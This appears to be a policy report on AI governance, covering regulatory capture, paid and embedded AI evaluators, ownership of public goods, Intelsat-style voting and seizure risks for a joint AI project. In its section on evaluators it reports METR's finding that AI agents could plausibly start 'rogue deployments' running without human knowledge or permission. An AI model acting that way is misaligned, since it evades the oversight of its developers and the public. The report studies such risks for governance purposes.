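The economist George Stigler explained capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by comparing what each side has at stake. If a safety rule costs five developers $200 million a year each and is worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people, the public gains three times what the developers lose. But each developer can afford lobbyists to fight the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend it for $10.

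Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States generally allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from road transport.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added the problem of information in 1991, with a model in which a legislature relies on an agency to discover something that the regulated firm would rather hide. If the agency finds it, the firm would spend as much as its whole gain from secrecy on favours to keep the agency's officials quiet. Those favours are worth less to the officials than the firm spends on them. The legislature can prevent the deal by paying the officials more for the evidence than the favours are worth to them, or by writing rules under which less depends on their report.

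Paying AI inspectors enough to prevent capture would be difficult. At its 2026 revenue, Anthropic would lose about $6.6 billion in sales if all its models were halted for 30 days. Just 0.1% of that, offered to an inspector as the prospect of a good job, would be $6.6 million, which is 26 times the $250,000 a year that this report assumed earlier it costs to employ an inspector.

Evidence on such job offers is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement. A lawyer can impress future employers by winning cases. An AI inspector might similarly build a reputation by finding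 dangers that others missed, if future employers could learn about them.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence on how to keep inspectors honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to commission a yearly audit from an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

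The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

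Under the old system, many auditors made up readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every plant they reported had broken the limit, only about 44% of the plants they passed on particulates were within it (41/93).

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from choosing better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters reduced theirs.

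The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. The plants also had a reason to respond, because the regulator could close them and sometimes did. More inspection alone achieved much less. In a second experiment, published by the same four economists in 2018, the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections of randomly chosen plants, and average emissions hardly changed. The regulator had already been visiting the worst polluters, so most of the extra visits went to plants with minor violations.

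An AI authority could copy the central payments fairly easily. Random assignment would help less if only four or five organisations could do the work, because a developer could build close ties with all of them. Repeating a months-long judgement about whether a model is deceiving its developers is also harder than measuring the smoke from a chimney a second time.

### Boeing's delegated certification

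The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei takes as his model for AI regulation, has long let manufacturers' employees make some safety findings on its behalf. The Boeing unit that did this had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A House of Representatives investigation cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did the delegated work said they had felt undue pressure.

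A staff shortage explains part of this, since the FAA would have needed far more engineers if it had delegated nothing. But the investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

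Other countries helped to correct the failure. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and most other regulators followed before the United States did. European officials, who had relied heavily on the FAA's original certification, carried out their own review before they let the MAX fly again. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who make safety findings on the agency's behalf and banned managers from pressuring them.

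Unlike Boeing's engineers, the private evaluators in Amodei's plan would work for someone other than the developer. But if the developer chose and paid them, they would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment.

### Corruption and patronage

Governments can also choose the wrong kind of ownership because it suits the politicians. Hart and colleagues extend their model to a case where a corrupt politician decides who will own a prison and an honest official later negotiates the contract. A private owner expects to get half of the contract's surplus, so if many companies want the prison, the politician can demand a bribe of that size. Someone appointed to manage a public prison would pay nothing, because the official could still replace them before signing the contract.

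In the earlier worked example, when cost-cutting did harm worth 80% of what it saved, the surplus was 0.60 under private ownership and 1.82 under public ownership with a replaceable manager. If the basic service adds nothing to those figures, a corrupt politician could collect a bribe of 0.30 by choosing private ownership and nothing by choosing public ownership. Choosing private ownership for the bribe would reduce society's surplus by 1.22.

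Patronage has the opposite effect. Politicians who want to reward unions or other supporters with jobs and high wages find this easier in a public body, so they keep too much work in-house. Hart and colleagues point out that this can make quality too high, as they suspect it did at some European state airlines. An international AI project might likewise employ more safety testers than it needed, which would be fairly harmless waste. Patronage would do more damage if members filled senior research posts by nationality or insisted on data centres in the wrong places.

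In a footnote, the paper also discusses laziness, which has much the same effect as corruption. Lazy officials write bad contracts and fail to enforce them, and private ownership locks the government into the result. An AI licence that expired every year would bind the government for less time than a long prison contract, though a lazy authority might renew it without review.

Which problem is worse will vary by country. An international body would include both kinds of country, and its designers could not assume that honest governments would always outvote the rest.

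### Many masters

Even if joint owners are all honest, they also face what economists call common agency, in which several principals try to direct one agent. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this problem in 1986, and Avinash Dixit later used it to explain why public bodies often have weak incentives.

Suppose a project's members reward its director for careful work but can measure that work only roughly. The director dislikes the risk this creates and wants compensation for it. Let *r* stand for the importance of that risk, and suppose that an extra unit of care is worth 1 to the members in total. In a standard version of the model, the best reward per unit from a single owner, and the combined reward from *n* members who each set their own, are

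1/(1 + r) for a single owner, and 1/(1 + nr) for *n* members

If *r* is 0.5, a single owner would offer about 0.67, while nine members together would offer only 0.18, because each member counts only its own share of the benefit but has to compensate the director for all the extra risk. The members could restore the full reward by agreeing on it. In practice they may want different things, and if one rewards speed and another rewards caution, the director can always find a member who approves of the latest decision.

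Members also have a reason to leave the checking to others. If a thorough audit of the project costs $20 million and is worth $10 million to each of nine members, it is worth doing for the group, but no member would pay for it alone. A permanent audit office with a fixed share of the budget would solve that problem. A member with enough votes could still control the office, much as a company can capture its regulator.

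An international body that owns frontier AI and also judges its safety has a conflict of interest, however many members the body has. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In the early 1970s, public hearings revealed that some experts in the commission's laboratories doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Congress split the commission, and a separate safety regulator began work in 1975.

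Private ownership doesn't remove this conflict if the government wants the industry to grow. Before the 2011 accident at the Fukushima plant, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the plant's private operator had in effect captured its regulators. A state that licensed AI developers while counting on them for economic growth and military power would have a similar conflict.

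### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, when some of the worst risks might already have arisen through the company's own use of it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can test from outside. But the access that lets evaluators find problems also makes them depend on the company.

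On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had received access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the six with the examiners who work inside large banks. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and found its staff too deferential. One person told him that examiners had been captured within three weeks of arriving. Bank examiners at least work for a public body with legal powers, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

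OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table includes the terms OpenAI published in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What the company can do | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| METR, inside Anthropic from October | Require redactions in agreed categories, and decide what belongs in them | Its findings, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
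| Anthropic's other evaluators | Give less access than METR has | Less than METR can |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI | Redact confidential information and ask for delays | Findings within an agreed scope |

A company's formal powers don't reliably predict how much it will redact. Under the August terms, Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing. Anthropic had lost its veto by the time of METR's October assessment, yet it redacted that assessment heavily. The earlier reviewers had seen only Anthropic's own report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Readers can't easily tell whether heavy redaction means that a company is hiding something or that it let the evaluators see a great deal.

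According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised evaluators editorial independence, but before the evaluators started work there, both companies sought significant control over what they could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but evaluators would be less able to compare companies and would depend more on a single one.

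METR has acknowledged that this dependence affected its early 2026 assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR needed good relations with the companies, so it contested relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

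Still, METR published a conclusion that was unflattering to all four companies. It found that their AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR stands by its findings, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR's dependence on the companies seems to have softened the report without determining its conclusions.

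The evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the biggest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic itself says that evaluators need financial independence. In the same piece, it says in effect that it is breaking this rule because the pooled or government money it would prefer does not yet exist.

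Accenture is a huge firm with many other clients, so it could afford to lose this one. The same was true of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account had far more to lose than the firm as a whole. More than half of the money was for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

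Donations can create conflicts of interest too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, for allowing donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also does not cover evaluators' recent jobs or pending job offers. Bak-Coleman adds that no such standard can remove evaluators' fear that they will not be invited back after an unfavourable report.

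Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, strong social ties to the companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges is right about authority, since METR cannot stop a training run or fine anyone. But Gyges judges METR by what a government regulator could do, and METR can still tell the government and the public things they would not otherwise know.

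A public authority could fix several of these problems by applying the Gujarat system. It could choose the evaluators, guarantee their access by law and pay them from a levy on compute. The resident inspectors described earlier would cost about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly $81 for each of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

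### Whether licensing protects large developers

Critics often say that large AI developers support licensing because it would burden smaller rivals. This fits Stigler's view that every industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it. A licence costing $50 million a year would take 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but 25% of the revenue of a start-up earning $200 million a year.

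Regulation can favor large companies even when nobody intends it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Websites were more likely to keep large suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

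Amodei writes that Anthropic will put substantial money behind its proposals for regulation, so it is reasonable to suspect that the company wants rules that shut out newcomers. But if that were its only aim, it would have had reason to ask for costly licences sooner. Instead, it supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois before it called for mandatory tests, and it says that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless costs. Anthropic also estimates that its suggested compute threshold would cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

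None of this proves good motives, but a rule can help incumbents and still make AI safer. The rule's details matter more than who supports it. A compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, at least until algorithms improved enough to make small training runs dangerous. A levy of $81 per chip would cost Anthropic about $97 million a year and a company with 1,000 chips about $81,000. A limited number of licences, or an exemption for models already on the market, would be much more suspicious.

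International ownership is also open to capture. An exclusive project would shut out every newcomer by law, and the companies it hired would have more reason to defend that law than any licensed developer has to defend licensing.

### How capture would show itself, and who could correct it

| Regime | Possible signs of capture | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| National licensing | The authority hardly ever refuses a licence, and its officials often leave to join developers | Legislators, courts, competitors or foreign regulators |
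| International inspection | Inspectors avoid the most powerful members or soften reports about them | Other members, by sending a different team or using their own intelligence |
| Shared stakes in private developers | Governments oppose safety rules that would lower the value of their shares | Governments and voters without a stake |
| Exclusive project | Managers relax a test after a model fails it, or choose contractors by nationality | The members, or an inspectorate with its own budget and the power to stop work |

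Some of these signs are ambiguous. An authority might refuse few licences because developers have learned to comply. Comparing two inspectors of the same site is more informative. Many American banks have a state and a federal supervisor who take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used this schedule to compare the two and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors seem to have been more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy.

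National and international AI inspectors could take turns in the same way. If the national team regularly gave a developer better marks, other governments would have evidence of favouritism without understanding every test. The comparison would not reveal any bias both teams shared, for example if both hoped to work for the same company.

The members of an exclusive project would all have an interest in favorable test results. But they could pay two teams from separate budgets to test each model without seeing each other's results, and require the project to publish any disagreement between the teams before releasing the model.

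## Which states would join, and who would hold the votes

A joint project or an inspectorate with good safeguards against capture could still fail if the countries with most of the compute stayed out. The United States would probably pay for most of any frontier project, while other countries might care more about whether it was safe or whether they could use it. Economists have studied a similar problem in schools and aid projects, where the party doing the work often isn't the one that values it most.

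### Who should own a public good

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Under Hart's theory, whoever makes the most important investment should usually own an ordinary good. Besley and Ghatak reach a different conclusion for public goods in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001).

In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the children but can't do the work itself. The two can't write a contract about quality, so they bargain after the government has spent the money. If the government owns the school, it will finish the improvement whatever the charity does, because it has already paid. The charity then gets its 5 without paying anything. The government would spend 2 to gain 1, so it doesn't invest.

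If the charity owns the school, it still needs the government's help to finish. The two split the total gain of 6 equally, which means the charity pays the government 2. The government ends up with 3, or 1 after its costs, so it does invest. Besley and Ghatak conclude that the party that values a public good most should own it, even if somebody else makes the whole investment.

Suppose the United States is in the government's position, and the improvement is a better way of testing models. It is worth 1 to Americans and 5 to everyone else. In Besley and Ghatak's general model, the American return on a little more of this work would be

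½(1 + 5)b − ½(5 − 1)B = 3b − 2B

where *b* is what the work adds if everyone cooperates and *B* is what it would add if talks broke down. The second term is negative because the other countries would enjoy most of the benefit without an agreement, which puts them in a stronger position to refuse payment. The table sets *b* at 1 and assumes that half of the work would survive without the American team.

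| Owner | Value of the work if talks fail (B) | American return |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Other countries | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both, each with a veto | 0 | 3 |

The United States has the weakest incentive to do the work when it is the sole owner, and the strongest when it and the other countries can veto each other's decisions, although these vetoes reduce the other countries' incentive to invest. Besley and Ghatak find that joint ownership can therefore be best when the party that cares less makes the more important investment. This finding supports giving other countries a real veto over safety decisions, even if they contribute little money or expertise.

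The result holds only if the owner cannot give the project away. If the charity could hand the school over after the government had invested, the charity would get 5 instead of 3. The government would expect this and not invest. The same problem arises if a host can seize a joint project, because other countries have no reason to pay for work that the host would finish anyway after a takeover. The example also treats the charity as one party, whereas eight countries sharing the benefit would each prefer the others to pay.

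### Why the investor may still need a share

Schmitz (2012), in *Incomplete contracts and optimal ownership of public goods*, shows that the result depends on an equal split of the gains from bargaining. Let π be the share that goes to the other countries. The United States should then be the owner if

π × American valuation > (1 − π) × other countries' valuation

With valuations of 1 and 5, this requires π to be more than five-sixths. If both sides valued safety equally, the side with less bargaining power should own the project, because it would leave the other side more of the reward for its work. The United States has most of the chips and could walk away, so its share of the gains would probably be large. That strengthens the theoretical case for ownership by others but makes the United States less likely to accept such an arrangement.

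Negotiations can also break down. In *Government versus private ownership of public goods* (Schmitz, 2015), this possibility makes the best owner depend on who is better at the work as well as on who values it. In *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods in the Presence of Transaction Costs* (Müller and Schmitz, 2017), the investor must pay a cost before talks can begin. If this cost is small, the party that values the good most should own it, and if it is too large for talks ever to happen, the investor should. In between, the best owner can be a party that neither invests nor values the good most, because its ownership makes failing to reach an agreement so unattractive that the investor pays to negotiate. If AI progress became too fast for nine governments to negotiate each decision, these models would favour leaving control with whoever did the work.

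Two further papers give the United States a stronger claim. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2010) argues in *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods* that if the party that values the good less is indispensable and the other is replaceable, the indispensable party should always be an owner or joint owner. Francesconi and Muthoo (2006) argue in *Control Rights in Public-Private Partnerships* that when one party can easily exclude the other from a good, control should go to the main investor, regardless of who cares more about the good.

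AI combines both kinds of good. A developer can easily cut Brazil off from a model, but nobody can exclude Brazil from the benefit of avoiding a worldwide catastrophe. A project could therefore leave commercial decisions to the main investor and require wider consent for releasing dangerous models. These decisions are hard to separate when a safety test delays a profitable product. Members may also disagree about the values a model should have, which resembles what Besley and Ghatak call "ideology". They find that a party invests less if the owner can shape the project to fit the owner's own preferences, so their main result can fail when the disagreement is large.

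### The votes in Intelsat for AGI

In MacAskill's plan, shareholders vote in proportion to their equity, except that companies get no votes. The United States gets 52% of the equity, the other eight founders together get 15%, and countries in good standing get 10%. The American share of the votes therefore depends on who buys the remaining 23%.

| Who votes | Votes in total | American share | Extra votes needed for two-thirds |
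|---|---|---|---|
| Every share, because only countries buy the 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries buy half of the 23% and companies the rest | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies buy all of the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Companies buy all of it, and countries in good standing cannot vote | 67 | 77.6% | 0 |

The last row is possible because the draft treaty describes influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and a country can be in good standing without joining. The third row would also apply on the first day if unsold shares carried no votes. Other countries would have to buy slightly more than one percentage point of the equity to bring the United States below two-thirds.

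If every share votes, the nine founders together have 67%, barely more than the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If the eight founders other than the United States held equal stakes, losing one of them would reduce the total to 65.1%, and the rest would need votes from non-founders. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have the required votes by itself.

The plan's main check on American power would then be a second rule, that two-thirds of the founders must also agree. With nine founders, the United States would need five others, so the Five Eyes countries alone would fall one short, and any four founders could block a decision. But that rule appears only in the plan's summary. The draft treaty in the same Forethought note requires two-thirds of the vote share, but not two-thirds of the founders. As drafted, it could let the United States decide alone when to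 release a model, which countries were in good standing and how to amend the treaty. The omission may be an oversight in what MacAskill calls work in progress.

Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the other countries cannot pass or block them with their 48%. The treaty's list of major decisions does not mention pausing a training run, but the treaty does require a two-thirds vote to agree on a policy for developing AI responsibly. That policy could include rules for when to pause. If it did not cover a particular danger, the majority owner would decide what to do, as an owner does whenever a contract leaves something open.

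### How the real Intelsat loosened American control

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes how the original Intelsat dealt with the same problem. It is a rough note that takes much of its information from conversations with language models, so some details may be wrong.

Under the first agreement of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, which lasted from 1964 to 1973, each country's votes were based on its expected share of long-distance telephone traffic. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% of the votes in total, and the existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. This guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, so it must have started with about 61% (50.5/0.83). Western Europe had roughly 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the remaining 8.5%.

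An American majority was not enough for 14 important kinds of decision, including budgets, contracts and the choice of satellites. If the members could not agree unanimously, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least one European country. After 60 days the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without Europe, so the Europeans could delay those decisions and bargain over them but not block them indefinitely.

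A similar rule would strengthen MacAskill's plan. If major decisions required the support of the United States plus holders of another 12.5% of all equity, company purchases could not give the United States sole control. The other founders' 15% would be enough to approve a decision with the United States, but founders holding more than 2.5% between them could block one that no country outside the founding group supported. However, a 60-day limit would suit satellite contracts better than a decision to release a dangerous model.

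The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. Important board decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, so the United States could not block one without at least three allies. Its share of the vote later fell with its use of the system, to roughly a quarter in the 1980s and a fifth by the late 1990s.

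The other members gained influence partly because they used the satellites more. MacAskill's plan also begins with a temporary treaty. But the United States might concede less in negotiating the permanent one, because a country that hosts the most capable AI could need its partners less each year.

Intelsat's monopoly did not last. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. France and West Germany built their own Symphonie satellites, but the United States agreed to launch them only if the two countries did not use them commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979. The United States has similar power over AI today because it controls advanced chips. Using that power to protect a joint project could push excluded countries to develop their own chips.

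In 1984 President Reagan decided that private satellite systems competing with Intelsat were in the national interest. An American company, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988, the year the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. It filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and the Luxembourg satellite company SES bought it in 2025.

Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept for a multilateral project to build a commercially and strategically important technology. Intelsat built its network, but its strongest member helped end its monopoly after coming to prefer competition. An exclusive AI project could lose its monopoly the same way, which would be much more dangerous if the project needed that monopoly to be able to pause development.

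Voting rules have strongly affected who joins other international organisations. Governments readily accept unanimity, because nobody can outvote them, but it makes decisions slow. Powerful countries like weighted votes, which give weaker countries more reason to fear exploitation. Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because it wanted weighted votes and did not get them. The major trading powers used pressure to get countries to join the World Trade Organization. They withdrew from the earlier trade agreement and signed a new one, so any country that wanted to keep the benefits of trading with them under an agreement had to follow. MacAskill's plan to cut uncooperative countries off from trade in AI is similar, but it would work only if the United States wanted the new agreement.

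### Seizure by the host

Votes matter only as long as the host respects them. The other eight founders of Intelsat for AGI would pay in proportion to their equity, so they would cover $150 billion of a $1 trillion training run, or about $19 billion each on average. If the largest run cost $38 billion, as the lower forecast implies, they would pay $5.7 billion in total. In either case, they could not take home most of what they paid for.

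A host has more reason to seize a project that succeeds than one that fails, so its partners could lose the best outcomes and keep the worst. Suppose the eight partners invest $150 billion, and their share is equally likely to be worth $600 billion or $100 billion, an expected value of $350 billion. If the risk of seizure were 40% whether or not the project succeeded, the expected value would fall to $210 billion, and the investment would still be worthwhile. But if the host would seize a successful project 80% of the time and never seize an unsuccessful one, the overall risk would still be 40%, yet the expected value would be only $110 billion (0.5 × 0.2 × 600 + 0.5 × 100). That is less than the partners invested, so they would do better not to join.

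MacAskill proposes putting half of the project's compute outside the United States. If the United States seized the rest, its partners would still have working data centres, but it would need only one copy of the weights to run the model. It could also add chips from private companies to the ones it had seized, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Dispersing the project's sites would protect the partners much better if the project owned most of the world's chips.

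If the founders' shutdown switches worked by sending a "stop" signal, a host could cut the cable and keep the chips running. In Bostrom's version, data centres run only while signed messages keep arriving, so cutting the cable would stop them. The host's engineers would still try to remove this lock or move the weights to other chips, so the designers would have to build the lock into hardware that was hard to alter.

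A strong switch could become a tool for hold-up. If each of nine founders could use it alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or to win an unrelated dispute, the chance of at least one such shutdown in any given year would be 17% (1 − 0.98⁹). Requiring three founders to act together would reduce this to less than 0.1% if their decisions were independent. But in a real crisis the founders would influence one another, and a host could pressure the hesitant ones.

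Splitting the decryption key among the founders protects the model's weights only while they are stored, and a project that used its model for research day and night would keep decrypted weights in its chips almost all the time. The host could also order the company that did the work, and the staff on its territory, to continue under new management. Another country with a copy of the weights might find it hard to improve the model without those people.

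The partners' best protection may be their place in the chip industry. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential materials and parts. Forethought's note lists several threats the partners could make, such as refusing to supply the United States, selling to China or banning their citizens from working on American projects. Before signing, the partners could use these threats to win better terms. The threats would also deter a host that expected to need new chips for years, but would do less to deter one that thought its existing chips could give it a decisive lead within months.

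A host can also expel inspectors, as Iran and North Korea have done. Other countries could then no longer monitor the site, but they would not lose a $19 billion investment. If the eight partners paid 15% of the $1.3 billion a year that resident inspectors might cost, they would pay $195 million a year.

The two arrangements also differ in what a host gains by breaking them. A host that seized a joint project would take a system its partners had helped to build. Expelling inspectors would give it no new chips or models. Its companies would keep what they already had, and the expulsion would warn everyone else. Countries that had held back their own AI programmes because they trusted the inspectors would still have lost time, but joining an inspection agreement puts much less at risk than investing in a project on another country's territory.

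### What the United States has refused

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Earlier that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for an international framework to manage AI risks and asked leading countries to share information about new dangers.

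America's two leading AI developers were asking for something close to the oversight Trump rejected. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were due to brief the Security Council on AI and international security the next day. Trump had earlier called the existential threat from AI a hoax. Neither the United States nor China backed the Call for Control that other countries issued that week.

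The American position leaves some room for agreements among allies. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework for governing AI but urged countries to form partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with the supply chain for chips and AI. Several of the countries MacAskill proposes as founders are in that supply chain. A partnership that began with promises to buy and sell chips could in principle grow into a joint project, though Helberg presented this one as a way to create opportunities rather than restrict AI.

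MacAskill thinks the United States might join a project to share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips, while keeping control of most decisions. If American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, the main attraction is sharing costs. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they might concede much more, and other countries might make much more serious threats. He thinks a project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to expect something like electricity or the internet. Trump's speech fits neither case very well, since he said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and gave that as a reason not to slow it down.

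### The organisation in Shanghai

China has built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twelve of the signatories are Asian and ten are African, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia and Serbia (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan are among the Asian signatories (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

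By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) report. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

The lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), who went through the treaty article by article, writes that the organisation will deal only with civilian AI. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build their own skills, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source development. Its stated purposes include addressing AI risks jointly, but its listed functions include no inspections, licences or limits on training, and it will not own frontier compute.

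Its voting rules are far more equal than those of Intelsat for AGI. Members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. At least two-thirds of the members must attend, which would be 26 of 38. If only 26 attended and nobody abstained, 18 votes would be enough. China can't outvote the others, though it hosts the headquarters and is far ahead of most members in AI. Equal votes are easier to offer in a body that can't order China to stop a training run. A member can leave with at least a year's notice.

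The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China risks little by supporting the idea while the United States refuses, so nobody yet knows whether it would let foreign inspectors into its own data centres. It could also veto any attempt by the Security Council to punish it.

| Position in late 2026 | What it leaves possible | What it rules out for now |
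|---|---|---|
| The United States rejects global regulation but supports partnerships with free-market economies | National licensing, foreign shares in American companies, and perhaps an allied project under American control | International inspectors with a right to enter American sites, and a worldwide exclusive project |
| China accepts oversight within the UN and has founded its own organisation | Common standards, and perhaps inspection if the United States accepts the same rules | Probably membership of a project with an American majority |
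| Countries that signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration want stronger safeguards | Inspection on their own territory, rules for models sold there, and a bridge-power laboratory | Nothing, but they can't bind the two leading powers |
| Other members of the Shanghai organisation want access to AI and a say in its rules | Joining other agreements as well, if these offer them something | Nothing so far |

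Countries that want stronger rules could start without the United States and China, but only about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside those two countries. An exclusive project that covered so little compute could not stop anybody from racing. Members of an inspection agreement of the same size could still test methods, train inspectors, and require foreign developers to accept inspections before selling to the members' citizens. The European Union already applies its AI Act to American models sold in Europe. A developer might respond to an inspection requirement by withdrawing a model from the members' markets, and the requirement would not apply to a model it kept for its own research.
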